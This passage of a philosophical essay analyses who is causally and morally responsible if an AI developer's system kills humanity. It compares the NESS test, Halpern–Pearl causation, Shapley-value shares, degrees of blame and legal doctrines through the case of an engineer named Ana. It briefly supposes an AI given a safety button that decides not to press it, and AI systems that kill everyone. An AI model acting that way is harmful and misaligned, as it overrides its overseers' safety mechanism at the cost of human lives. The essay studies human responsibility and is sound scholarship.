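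Wright and Puppe illustrate pre-emption with a victim who drinks a poison that has no antidote, but is killed with an axe before it takes effect. The poison guaranteed her death, but they argue that it doesn't belong to a sufficient set, because every condition for death by poisoning must actually have held, including that she was still alive when the poison started to work. B's system doesn't belong to one either, because it needed living people to kill in June and there were none.

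This answer depends on knowing how the victim died, so investigators can apply the test only after they have established the facts.

The test also covers cases in which no single act is necessary or sufficient. If three directors vote for a plan that needs two votes, each vote forms a sufficient pair with one of the others, so all three votes are causes.

Courts have dealt with much larger groups. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered the harm a victim of child abuse suffered from knowing that many people possessed images of the abuse. The court described alternatives to the but-for test as a kind of legal fiction, but it still treated each offender's possession of the images as a cause of her harm. Wright and Puppe think the court used the NESS idea, though not very clearly.

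### One engineer's code

Suppose that company A alone builds a lethal system that kills everyone. As in the earlier case, A had 1,000 interchangeable staff, including Ana, and needed only 900, so each person's counterfactual contribution is zero.

The NESS test gives a different answer. Ana and any 899 of her colleagues, together with the chips, the data and the decision to release the system, were enough to kill everyone. Without Ana, that set has only 899 staff, which is not enough. So Ana's work is a cause of extinction, and so is the work of each of the other 999 staff.

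Working at A would not by itself make her a cause. If her team's code went into a different product, or if A deleted it before training the lethal system, the code would not be a necessary part of any set of conditions sufficient for the extinction. To show that she was a cause, someone would have to trace her work into the lethal system.

Ana's work could also contribute to the outcome by influencing other people's decisions. Wright holds that information contributes to a decision if the person deciding considered it and it counted in favour of that decision. Suppose Ana wrote one of ten reassuring safety reports, and A's executives weighed all ten before releasing the system. Her report was then one of the causes of the release, even if the other nine alone would have persuaded them.

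The test's developers disagree about whether a small addition to something already sufficient counts as a cause. Suppose killing everyone takes two units of some capability, a colleague's work supplies two, and Ana's supplies one more. Wright would count Ana's work as a cause, because he would describe the colleague's work as supplying "at least one unit", which is true, and Ana's unit is then needed to reach two. Puppe rejects this use of "at least", and on her version Ana's work is not a cause, because the colleague's was enough by itself. An engineer who slightly improves a system that could already have killed everyone might therefore be a cause on Wright's version but not on Puppe's.

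Another difficulty arises when people's choices only make extinction more likely. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts the NESS test to groups of agents. Under this version, an agent is responsible if some group's choices guarantee the outcome when hers are included but not when they are left out. But if A's staff give A only a 10% chance of building a lethal system, their choices don't guarantee extinction.

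How much this matters depends on what the 10% means. It may reflect people's ignorance about a system whose outcome is already determined. In that case, if everyone dies, there was a sufficient set all along. If the 10% reflects real chance, the test has to allow for causes that only raise a probability. Mu and Najib's numerical measure does this, and Wright thinks his account still applies in a partly random world.

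### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have a more formal way of identifying what they call actual causes, meaning the causes of one particular event. "Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim, while "his smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about actual causation. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, represent a situation by variables and by equations that state how some variables depend on others. For the three developers, let A, B and C each equal 1 if that company releases a lethal system and 0 if it doesn't, and let E equal 1 if everyone dies. Then

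E = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1 or C = 1.

The definition keeps the but-for test but applies it while holding parts of the situation fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, something is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** The suspected cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2:** If the suspected cause had been different, and some chosen set of other variables (possibly none) had kept their actual values, the outcome would not have happened.
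- **AC3:** No smaller part of the suspected cause meets the other two conditions. Without this rule, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire.

In the original 2001 version, AC2 instead lets the other variables take values they didn't actually have, subject to a further check that the suspected cause would still have produced the outcome. Halpern and Pearl tightened that check in 2005 after a counterexample, and Halpern's 2015 version replaced it with the simpler rule above.

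Suppose first that all three systems strike on the same day. On the original version, A's release is a cause by itself, because it would have decided the outcome if B and C had released nothing. On the 2015 version, B and C can be held fixed only at what they actually did, which was to release their systems, and then everyone dies with or without A. The cause is all three releases together, since nobody dies if all three are removed, and removing fewer would not be enough. A's release is what Halpern calls *part of* a cause. He notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes on this version.

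If A's system kills first, the model needs extra variables for which system did the killing. B's and C's systems killed nobody. If we hold those two facts fixed and remove A's release, nobody dies, so A's release is a cause by itself. B's release isn't part of a cause, because removing it changes the outcome only if A's is removed too, and removing A's is enough by itself.

The 2015 version also handles the company that has 1,000 staff and needs 900. If Ana and 99 colleagues refuse, the system still gets built, but if one more colleague refuses, only 899 people remain and it doesn't. The smallest causes that include Ana are therefore groups of 101 people, which makes her part of a cause. The NESS test reaches the same answer by grouping her with 899 colleagues whose work, with hers, was enough to build the system, whereas the Halpern–Pearl definition groups her with 100 whose refusal, with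 hers, would have been enough to stop it.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) helps explain this agreement. It gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition are equivalent, and those conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one. Still, two approaches with different starting points both make Ana a cause, which gives some support for calling her one.

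### Causing, contributing and enabling

Ordinary language makes finer distinctions than the NESS test. People might say that the executive who released A's system *caused* the extinction, that Ana *contributed* to it, that the company's chip supplier *enabled* it, and that Ana's old algebra teacher had nothing to do with it. If A's system ran on the supplier's chips and Ana used the algebra in her code, all four are causes on the NESS test. The finer words may describe differences in causation or something else.

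The extinction had no sole cause. The executive's order would have killed nobody without a system to release, and the system needed engineers and chips. John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that the cause of an event, strictly speaking, is the whole set of conditions that together produce it, and that people pick out one or two to suit their purposes. "Contributed" often suggests a partial rather than a sole cause, and in that sense both the executive and Ana contributed. If Ana says "I only contributed", that might be a good reason for her to get less of the blame, but she is conceding that she was one of the causes.

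Causes can also be direct or remote. The executive acted shortly before the deaths, while the algebra lessons took place years earlier. The choices that other people made in between seem more important than the length of time. After the lessons, Ana chose a career and accepted a job, and then the executive chose to release what she had helped to build. Time alone can't be what matters, because a bomb with a ten-year timer is as much a cause of the deaths as one that goes off at once.

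In law, a wrongdoer may escape liability if the injury happened only because of some other, highly unexpected cause. Wright and Puppe treat this as a limit on legal responsibility that applies only after the wrongdoer's conduct has passed the test for causation. The rule would be little use to Ana, since there is nothing unexpected about an AI company releasing the system its engineers built. The executive might try to use it by pointing to what the AI did after its release, which raises the separate question of whether an AI's own actions count as an intervening cause.

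There is a better argument for leaving the teacher out, but it doesn't apply in this example because the algebra itself is in the code. Halpern and Pearl point out that one event can cause a second, and the second can cause a third, without the first causing the third. For example, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves her life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused her to survive. If the teacher had merely annoyed Ana into changing schools, the teacher might similarly not be a cause of the extinction.

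The chip supplier's case depends on the distinction between a cause and an enabling condition. A forest fire needs oxygen and dry wood as well as a lit match, but people usually call only the match the cause. In Halpern and Pearl's approach, whoever builds the model decides which factors can vary and which belong to the background. An inquiry into A's management might take the supply of chips for granted, while an official who controls chip exports would treat it as the main variable. Halpern and Pearl welcome this, because it turns an argument about causes into an argument about which model represents the situation better. So the supplier can't show it wasn't a cause just by choosing a model that puts its chips in the background.

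Perhaps we can settle the matter by considering what is normal. Halpern argued in a 2008 paper that equations alone don't capture people's judgements about causes, and he added a theory of defaults, or what usually happens. Selling chips is normal and releasing a system that might kill everyone is not, which would explain why people blame the executive first. This seems right as an account of how people talk, but it has an awkward consequence as an account of responsibility. If enough companies built dangerous systems, building them would become normal, and each engineer would begin to look like a background condition.

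None of the three distinctions removes anyone from the list of causes, but they help explain whom people single out, and they may affect how much each person is to blame.

### If almost everyone is a cause

The list of causes is very long, and includes A's cleaners if the offices couldn't have run without them, the customers whose subscriptions paid for the chips, and the parents of everyone involved. It gets even longer if failing to act can be a cause. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, discusses a well-known version of this problem. If a man's failure to water a friend's plant caused it to die, then so did the Queen of England's failure, since the plant would also have lived if she had watered it. By the same reasoning, everybody who could have stopped A and didn't is a cause of extinction. This view could count billions of people as causes of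 their own extinction, so it doesn't help Ana much in judging her job.

Defenders of the view can accept that everyone on the long list is a cause but deny that they are all morally responsible, because being a cause is only one condition of responsibility. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Sartorio cites, also required that the person could or should have foreseen that her conduct was likely to lead to the harm, and that the harm didn't come about in some freakish way. The algebra teacher had no reason to expect that her lessons would help to kill everyone, whereas Ana has read the warnings. These conditions rule out most people on the list, though perhaps not the customers, who may have read the same warnings.

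Intention is less useful for deciding who is responsible. It separates a murderer from a careless driver, but hardly anyone at A wants humanity to die. If only people who intended extinction were responsible for it, neither the executive nor the teacher would be responsible.

A third reply is that some causes are bigger than others. Courts generally will not hold someone liable for a trivial contribution beside a much larger one, but Wright and Puppe regard this as a limit on liability, not a fact about causation. Sartorio argued in a 2020 article that causal contributions don't come in degrees. The NESS test gives her position some support, because an element is either necessary to a set or it isn't, and each of the 900 staff in a sufficient set is as necessary as the rest. Attempts to give people numerical shares therefore need some basis other than the NESS test.

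Only people who helped cause the extinction can be responsible for it, and which of them are responsible therefore depends mostly on what they knew or could have foreseen. This reliance on foreseeability makes the causal view more plausible, but also less independent than it first seemed.

### Responsible without being a cause

All of this assumes that a person must be a cause of extinction to be responsible for it. Sartorio argues that a person can be responsible for an outcome without being a cause of it. In her main example, a chemical leak at a plant will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms each press a button at the same time. They can't contact each other, but both know what to do. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes.

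She compares this with a second case, in which a machine is supposed to press the other button and jams. Her argument about the worker who keeps reading has three main steps:

1. **He is responsible for the explosion when the other worker also keeps reading.** Otherwise neither worker would be responsible, and two people could escape responsibility for a disaster simply because both had behaved badly.
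2. **His failure to press the button didn't cause the explosion when the machine jammed.** Pressing it would have achieved nothing.
3. **Whether a person or a machine left the other button up makes no difference to what his own failure caused.** If two rocks hit a window, it doesn't matter to the effect of one whether a person or a catapult threw the other.

It follows that his failure didn't cause the explosion in the case with two workers either, although he is responsible for it.

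Sartorio still thinks responsibility requires some connection to causes. On her alternative principle, a person is responsible for an outcome only if he is responsible for *something* that caused it, and that cause may include more than his own conduct. The failure of both buttons to go down together caused the explosion, and the workers share responsibility for that failure.

This reasoning also applies to larger groups. Sartorio imagines an election in which a bad candidate gets 30 votes and a good one gets 20, while 50 supporters of the good candidate stay at home. She argues that the good candidate's failure to get 11 more votes caused the defeat, though no single abstention did, and that each abstainer is responsible for that failure. At A, 101 refusals would have stopped the lethal system. On Sartorio's reasoning, each staff member could be responsible for the fact that fewer than 101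 people refused, even though no single refusal would have made a difference.

Her argument matters most for people who fail to prevent extinction, such as safety staff who ignore an alarm. Ana, however, acted by writing code, and if that code went into the lethal system, it already counts as a cause under the NESS test.

People who accept the NESS test will probably reject the second step. Leaving one button unpressed was enough, together with the leak, for the explosion to happen, so it looks like a necessary element of a sufficient set even when the other button is stuck. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability* explains that omissions usually contribute to a result by making a preventive process fail. On this approach, the worker is responsible because he *was* a cause, and no new principle is needed.

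Sartorio replies that this would make far too many things count as causes. A bystander who doesn't swim out to a drowning child would have caused her death even if sharks would have stopped him from reaching her. Worse, Sartorio's failure to carry an umbrella in Wisconsin would have caused the death of a plant in Argentina, because the plant would have lived if she had carried one and a man had been disposed to fly out and water it whenever she carried an umbrella.

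A defender of the NESS test could probably avoid the umbrella case by insisting that an omission must disable a process that was actually in place. The chemical plant had a real safety mechanism with two buttons, but nothing connected umbrellas to plants. The shark case is harder to dismiss. Someone who says that the worker caused the explosion despite the jammed button should probably also say that the bystander caused the drowning, which many people won't want to do.

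Another objection comes from Wright and Puppe, who call it illogical to treat a group of conditions as a cause while denying that any of its members is one. They are criticising J.L. Mackie, but the objection could also be raised against the cause that Sartorio puts in place of the individual failures. Sartorio has an answer. Her cause is the fact that at least one button stayed up, which is weaker than the fact that both did, and a weaker fact can be a cause when a stronger one isn't. If a girl cries on learning that her grandfather will die some day, and he has just died without her knowing, then she cries because he is mortal and not because he has died.

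One can also reject the first step. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, discuss a prisoner who will escape execution only if a clemency board and a governor both support him. Neither does, and he is executed and turns out to have been innocent. On their definition, an agent is responsible only if she could have prevented the harm whatever anyone else did. Neither the board nor the governor could have, so nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap and regard such gaps as a defect in how a decision is organised. Sartorio would more likely see the result as a reason to reject the definition. That seems the better response, since an innocent man died after two bad decisions.

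Finally, Sartorio's argument depends on a moral difference between a colleague who ignores a button and a machine that jams. Wright and Puppe describe a legal rule that makes a similar distinction. It limits liability if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway, but only if nobody is responsible for the other cause. A could use this defence if an asteroid had been about to hit the Earth, but not by pointing to B and C. If A had given the second button to an AI system and the system decided not to press it, Sartorio's two cases don't settle whether that would be more like a negligent colleague or a jammed machine.

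## Dividing the risk into shares

In Ana's example, the three developers are the only source of the 27.1% risk of extinction. It therefore seems reasonable to divide the 27.1 percentage points among them, and then to divide A's share among its staff.

Counterfactual contributions do not add up to the total risk. The three developers' contributions sum to 24.3 points, leaving 2.8 points unassigned, and the gap grows as the companies become more dangerous. If each had a 50% chance of building a lethal system, the total risk would be 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. Closing any one company would reduce it to 75%, so each would contribute 12.5 points. Together they would account for 37.5 points, leaving 50 unassigned. If all three were certain to build lethal systems, extinction would be overdetermined. Closing any one company would not prevent it, so every contribution would be zero.

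The sum of the contributions can also be too large. Suppose a developer, a chip maker and a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers) together create a 10% risk, and removing any one of them would eliminate it. Each then contributes the full 10 percentage points, so their responsibility adds up to 30 points for a 10-point risk. Dividing each contribution by three would correct this case, but no scaling can correct a case where every contribution is zero.

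### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing the gains when people achieve more together than they could separately, and others have since used it to divide costs. Each participant's share is the average of what she adds when she joins, taken over every order in which the participants could join one at a time.

The first developer to start work adds 10 points of risk. The second adds 9, because its system matters only if the first developer's is safe, which has a 90% chance. The third adds 8.1. There are six possible orders, and A comes first in two of them, second in two and third in two, so its share is

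(10 + 9 + 8.1) ÷ 3 = 9.03 points.

B and C get the same share, and the three shares add up to 27.1. In effect, the rule gives each company its own 8.1 points and a third of the remaining 2.8.

With n participants, let v(S) be the risk that a group S would create without the others. The share of participant i is then

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group joins before i.

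Averaging over imaginary orders may look arbitrary, but it is the only method that satisfies four fairly modest conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** The shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** Two participants who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Null participant:** Someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** If the total is the sum of two parts, people can divide each part separately and add the results, and the shares come out the same.

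Under the rule, A's 1,000 interchangeable staff then get equal shares of its 9.03 points. Each share is 0.00903 points, or about 90 in a million, which corresponds to roughly 723,000 expected deaths. This is close to Ana's counterfactual contribution of 81 in a million, but only because the companies' risks are fairly low and seldom overlap, as the table shows.

| Risk per developer | Total risk | A adds, if first | A adds, if last | A's Shapley share |
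|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 10 points | 8.1 points | 9.03 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50 points | 12.5 points | 29.2 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100 points | 0 points | 33.3 points |

A's counterfactual contribution is the risk it adds if it comes last. As the companies get more dangerous, this contribution rises and then falls to zero, while A's Shapley share keeps rising. That is an advantage of the Shapley share, since it would be strange if three companies could all reduce their responsibility by making sure that each of them was lethal.

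Ana's share also varies less than her contribution, which could be anything from zero to A's 8.1 points, depending on how many staff A could spare. Her share of A's 9.03 points is 90 in a million whether A needs all 1,000 staff or only 900. Even when A has staff to spare, she isn't a null participant, because she would add something to a group of 899.

### Sempere's defence

Nuño Sempere's 2019 post *Shapley values* is the best-known argument for using this rule to measure people's influence on the world. It is addressed to effective altruists who measure their influence by counterfactuals. One of its examples is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the world would have got calculus from the other, so by the counterfactual measure neither made a difference. The Shapley value gives each half the credit.

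In another of Sempere's examples, ten people separately replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. He stipulates that this causes a loss of 10 million units of value, and that all the damage is done once the first person releases a copy. Each of the ten can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway. Under the Shapley value, each is responsible for a loss of 1 million units.

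These are good examples, because a method that assigns nothing to anyone has plainly lost track of something. His example about hiring is less comfortable. An organisation has one post and several qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle, and whoever fills the post will produce 100 units of value. The organisation's counterfactual contribution is 100 and each applicant's is zero. With seven applicants, the Shapley value gives the organisation 87.5 units, since it adds everything unless it joins before all seven of them, which happens in one order out of eight. Each applicant gets about 1.8. (Sempere prints 85.71 and 2.38 for seven applicants, but these are the figures for six.)

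It seems fair that an employer with a queue of willing applicants should get most of the credit, or most of the responsibility if the job is harmful. But symmetry requires that all seven applicants get the same share, because the six who didn't get the job could have done it as well as the one who did. If Ana took the job at A, the candidates A rejected would be as responsible as she was for what she then did there.

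That can't be right. The natural repair is to decide first who took part, using something like the NESS test, and then divide the total only among those people. The rejected candidates are then excluded, and the organisation and its new employee get 50 units each. But the employee's share has now risen from 1.8 to 50 because other people were taken off the list, even though her work hasn't changed.

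### Who is on the list

The list also depends on how people group the participants. If all three developers are certain to be lethal, each has a third of the responsibility. If B and C then merge into one company, there are only two participants. A's share rises to a half, and the combined share of B and C falls from two thirds to a half, even though A has done nothing new and humanity is in as much danger as before.

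With the original numbers, this makes little difference. The merged company would have a 19% risk, and A's share would rise from 9.03 points to 9.05, the average of 10 and 8.1. At 50% per developer, A's share would rise from 29.2 points to 31.25. The problem is most serious when the overlap is largest, which is also when counterfactual contributions are least suitable and people have the most reason to want a different method.

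Sempere found a similar effect in his own figures. A government vaccinates 30% of a state's 10 million people, and a charity that sends out reminders raises this to 35%. If the two count as one participant each, they split the additional 500,000 vaccinations equally and the charity gets 250,000. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to one eleventh, or about 45,000. He reports this as a curious fact about cost-effectiveness, but it is a serious weakness in a measure of responsibility.

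Adding participants can change the shares as much as regrouping them does. In Ana's example, the 27.1% is divided among developers only. If all three buy their chips from one supplier and could build nothing without it, the supplier has a claim to be on the list too. When it joins, it adds the risk of whichever developers are already there, so its share is

(0 + 10 + 19 + 27.1) ÷ 4 = 14.0 points.

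That is more than half the total. Each developer's share falls from 9.03 to 4.36 points, and Ana's falls from 90 to about 44 in a million. Adding investors and power companies would reduce these shares further. A very long list of causes was not a problem for the previous account of responsibility, because calling the chip supplier a cause did not make Ana any less responsible. But when the shares have to add up to a fixed total, each name added to the list makes the others look less responsible.

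Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, argues that there is no single correct way to split an effect that several causes produce jointly. When there are two causes, such as two advertisements in one campaign, each gets its individual effect, but people can reasonably disagree about how to divide the joint part. He recommends reporting the lowest and highest amounts that a defensible split could give. If we treat A as one cause and B and C together as the other, A's range is 8.1 to 10 points in the original example. It is 12.5 to 50 points when each developer's risk is 50%, and 0 to 100 when extinction is certain. The Shapley value always lies inside the range, but its axioms don't resolve the disagreement. Ana's range is 81 to 100 in a million, which is narrow enough that she needn't care which split is right once she has settled who the participants are.

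### Degrees of responsibility

Other measures don't try to divide a total. One comes from Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, who extend the Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause. They ask how far a cause was from being decisive. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on this cause, its degree of responsibility is

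1 ÷ (k + 1).

Something that isn't a cause has a degree of zero.

When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote became decisive. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every winning vote is decisive, so each winning voter has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to about 1.8 in the first election and 6 in the second. A later paper on the measure, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), warns that although the degree lies between 0 and 1, it doesn't behave like a probability.

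If Ana's company had 1,000 staff and needed only 900, a hundred of her colleagues would have had to leave before her work became decisive. If the company's system killed everyone and no other company had built one, her degree of responsibility would be 1/101. This seems to fit how people talk, since she is more responsible than she would be at a company with 500 people to spare, and less responsible than at one with none.

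When one system pre-empts another, the degree of responsibility depends on a choice that Chockler and Halpern leave to whoever builds the model. If A's system kills everyone before B's can, A's degree is 1 if the model allows a case in which A's system is absent and B's inexplicably fails to kill anyone, and 1/2 if it rules that case out as unreasonable. Their measure also has the merger problem. When three systems, each certain to kill everyone, strike together, A's degree is 1/3, but it rises to 1/2 if B and C merge.

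They also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what she could know beforehand. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The man who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each man thought every rifle was equally likely to be the loaded one, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

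For company A, this produces a familiar number. If all the lethal systems strike together, A's degree of responsibility is 1 when it alone has built one, 1/2 when one rival has too, and 1/3 when both have. Its degree of blame is

0.1 × (0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/3) = 0.0903.

This matches company A's Shapley value of 9.03 points, but the two measures differ for individual staff. If A's 10% risk requires at least 900 of its 1,000 staff, Ana's degree of blame is about 988 in a million, eleven times her Shapley share, and the staff's degrees of blame add up to nearly 99 points. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgement needs, so 988 in a million is at most part of what someone would need to know to blame her.

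### Dividing blame and avoidable risk

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, try to include alternatives. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and if ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too. Judged one at a time, the fishermen are almost blameless, but the group is clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blame first and divide it afterwards. For each alternative that the group could have coordinated, they calculate

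(fall in the probability of the harm) × (N − extra cost) ÷ N,

and they take the highest result. N sets how much weight cost gets as an excuse. If no two fishermen speak the same language, agreeing to fish less might be so costly that the group has almost no blame. If a simple system of fines would have worked, it has a lot.

Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value. They justify this with a result Peyton Young proved in 1985, which replaces the null-participant and additivity axioms with a single condition, strong monotonicity. This condition says, roughly, that a person who adds more to every group's blame in one situation than in another should get at least as much blame in the first situation as in the second.

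On this approach, the amount to divide may be less than the whole risk. If A, B and C could all have stopped at an extra cost of a quarter of N, and this was their best option, their combined blame would be 27.1 × 0.75 = 20.3 points, or 6.8 each if they were alike in every relevant way. Three companies that could easily have agreed to stop would have more blame to divide.

But pessimism about one's colleagues can increase one's own blame. In another of the paper's examples, seven committee members vote on a bill that needs four votes, and five vote against it. One of the five believes that the members could have put effective pressure on each other to vote yes. Given her beliefs, the committee's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If she had thought that pressure would be less effective, the committee's blame would fall to 0.317 but hers would rise to 0.079. Her own vote may matter more when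 other people are hard to persuade. An engineer who says that A's staff would never organise could be in the same position.

Mu and Najib use the Shapley value to divide a probability directly, after subtracting whatever risk nobody could have avoided. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. The first car had a 20% chance of failing to stop if it braked, and the second a 60% chance. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, which leaves 88 percentage points to divide. The first car gets 64 and the second 24, because the first was more likely to stop if it braked.

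Ana's example has no unavoidable risk, since the probability of extinction is zero if every developer stops. A therefore gets the same 9.03 points as before. In a more realistic example, their method would give more responsibility to a developer that knew how to make its system safe but chose not to than to a rival that didn't know how. That seems right for those two choices, though the rival could also have chosen not to build the system.

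### Liability by market share

A court has had to divide responsibility among companies when nobody could tell which of them had done the harm. Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers alleged that they had developed cancer because their mothers took diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, during pregnancy. They sued drug manufacturers, but many companies had sold DES, and the women couldn't identify which had made their mothers' pills, according to a summary of the case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*.

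In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California voted four to three to create market-share liability, under which each manufacturer pays in proportion to its share of the market. A law review note, *California Expands Tort Liability Under the Novel "Market Share" Theory*, called the decision unprecedented because the women suing no longer had to show which company had caused their injuries.

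The rule makes sense for a drug with many victims. If one company sold 10% of the pills, it probably caused about 10% of the injuries, so over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm it did. Extinction would happen only once. If a system built by one of three companies killed everyone, that company would have done all of the harm, and charging each company a third would be wrong for all three.

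The court was also solving a different problem from Shapley's. Particular pills presumably caused each woman's injury, and the court used market shares because nobody had evidence of who had made those pills. In the case where three certainly lethal systems strike on the same day, everyone could know what each company did and still not know how to divide the responsibility. Market share would also be a poor guide there, since a small company's system can kill everyone just as a large company's can.

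Market-share liability doesn't extend to individuals. In a later DES case, the Supreme Court of California considered whether a manufacturer with 10% of national sales had a "substantial" share. One of A's 1,000 engineers accounts for one-thirtieth of 1% of the total risk.

### Choosing by shares

Sempere recommends using the Shapley value to make decisions as well as to assign credit. In one of his examples, twenty people can either join a project that is worth 100 units and needs all of them, or work separately and produce 10 units each. If everyone expects the others to join, counterfactual reasoning favors joining, because one person leaving would lose 100 units and gain only 10. The group then produces 100 units when it could have produced 200. If they compared Shapley values instead, each person's share of the project would be only 5 units, so all of them would choose to work separately.

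Derek Parfit described the opposite danger decades earlier in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), where he rejects counting by equal shares, which he calls the share-of-the-total view. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them only if all four take part. One of the four could instead save fifty other people by herself. By that count, her share of the first rescue would be 25 lives, so she leaves to save the fifty, and the hundred miners die, as Philosophy Now points out in retelling the case.

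A defender of the Shapley value can reply that Parfit's rescuer has done the calculation badly. She could save fifty people alone, and the rule should count this when it asks what she would add to each group. She adds 50 lives whenever she joins before the group of four is complete, which is in three quarters of the orders, and 100 when she joins last. Her share is then

(3 × 50 + 100) ÷ 4 = 62.5 lives.

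This is more than fifty, so she should stay and help the miners.

The reply works, but it makes the shares unnecessary. To calculate the 62.5, she had to know that a hundred people would live if she stayed and fifty if she left, and those two facts already settle what she should do. Weitze argues more generally that people who can fully describe a decision and carry out the best option will do better by choosing that option than by relying on shares. The twenty people in Sempere's example don't need shares either, only a way to agree on the separate work. Once they can compare 200 with 100, the choice is easy.

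So Ana should weigh the good she could do at A against her counterfactual contribution to the risk, not 90 in a million. If A's staff could decide together, she should use the whole company's counterfactual contribution instead.

Although Parfit objected to shares, he argued in the same chapter that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew this argument and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He kept looking for a way to condemn such acts, but he now thought that a consequentialist never needs to appeal to what people do together.

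### Whether responsibility adds up to one

The problems with lists and mergers all come from requiring the shares to add up to the total, but responsibility may not add up that way.

If three people plan a murder and stab the victim together, a court would treat each of them as fully guilty of murder, not guilty of a third of one. If a fourth person had joined in, the first three would be no less guilty. "Fully guilty" could mean only that a person has no excuse, which leaves open how much of the harm is his. But each of them helped cause the whole death, and it is hard to say which third of it any of them should answer for.

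People's counterfactual responsibility for an outcome doesn't have to sum to 100% either. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, which defends Parfit's view, gives the example of a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. The debater and the two judges who voted for her each made the difference between winning and losing. It's consistent to say that each of the three was responsible for the one victory, because each claim compares what happened with a different alternative.

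Friedenberg and Halpern mention a more radical objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group may be to blame for something without each member having a particular amount of blame. He compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour depends on how the ingredients combine, and nobody can say what fraction of it comes from the carrots. Friedenberg and Halpern think he would reject the efficiency axiom, because it requires dividing all of the group's blame among its members.

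Joint and several liability in law fits both views. It lets a victim recover the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then try to get some of the money back from the others. This might suggest that each is fully responsible, but Friedenberg and Halpern prefer to explain it by the law's aims other than measuring blame, such as making sure that the victim gets paid when one wrongdoer has disappeared or gone bankrupt. The victim can still recover the damages only once, so the payments add up to a fixed total, whether or not the blame does.

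This suggests that shares are useful for splitting a bill. Suppose a government made the three developers pay for a $271 million safety programme, at $10 million for each point of risk. Charging them by their Shapley values would cover the bill, at about $90 million each, while charging them by their counterfactual contributions would raise only $243 million. The counterfactual method would also raise nothing from the three companies that were each certain to cause extinction, and would collect $300 million for a $100 million bill from the developer, chip maker and cloud provider who all depend on each other.

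Credit is similar when there is a fixed amount to give out. If the 350 safety workers in the first microdoom model were interchangeable, each one's Shapley share would be the average of 291 microdooms, which would be a fair basis for dividing a prize among them.

Guilt doesn't come in a fixed amount, so dividing it into shares can be badly misleading. If A hired another 9,000 people and remained just as dangerous, Ana's share would fall from 90 to 9 in a million. That might be a good reason for her to pay less towards the safety programme, but she would still be doing the same work for the same company, with the same knowledge of what it might do.

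## Responsibility for taking part and for imposing risk

Some philosophers think Ana should be held responsible for taking part in A's project, or for the danger it poses to 8 billion people who never agreed to it. They think the size of her contribution matters much less.

### Kutz on the bombing of Dresden

In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which 1,000 planes with 8,000 crewmen started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of civilians. The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* points out that 999 planes would have killed just as many. Kutz holds every crewman accountable for the firestorm, even though each could say that he made no difference to the outcome and had no control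 over it.

Kutz's reason is that they had a project in common. Herlinde Pauer-Studer (2018) explains this in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* with Kutz's example of a picnic. One friend buys wine and another buys cheese, each for the picnic they are going to have together. Kutz calls this a participatory intention, which one person has but which aims at something a group will do. People with such an intention can say "we did it" about everything the group does, including the parts that others carried out. Each of them is accountable for all of it, regardless of how much difference they made.

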